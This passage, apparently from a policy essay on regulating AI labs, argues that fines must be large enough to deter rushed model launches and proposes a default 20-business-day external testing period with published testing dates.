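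Penalties let labs move quickly when the risk is low, but they have to be large to deter rushing. Suppose launching two weeks early is worth $20 million to a lab, and regulators have a one in four chance of discovering and proving that it tested too little. The fine has to exceed $80 million for the lab to expect a loss from launching early. New York's fine of $1 million for a first violation is far below that, though bad publicity would add to the penalty. The EU's maximum fine is high enough for a large company. But fines can't undo a catastrophe, and courts can't easily punish inadequate testing if the law doesn't define it.

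The most workable arrangement would probably make the EU's 20 business days a firm default for a lab's most capable models. Labs could use a shorter period for a small update, or when embedded testers confirmed in writing that they had finished. Each lab would publish its testing dates and face large fines for false or missed dates. A lab in a hurry would then have to start testing earlier, give outsiders better access or accept a later release.
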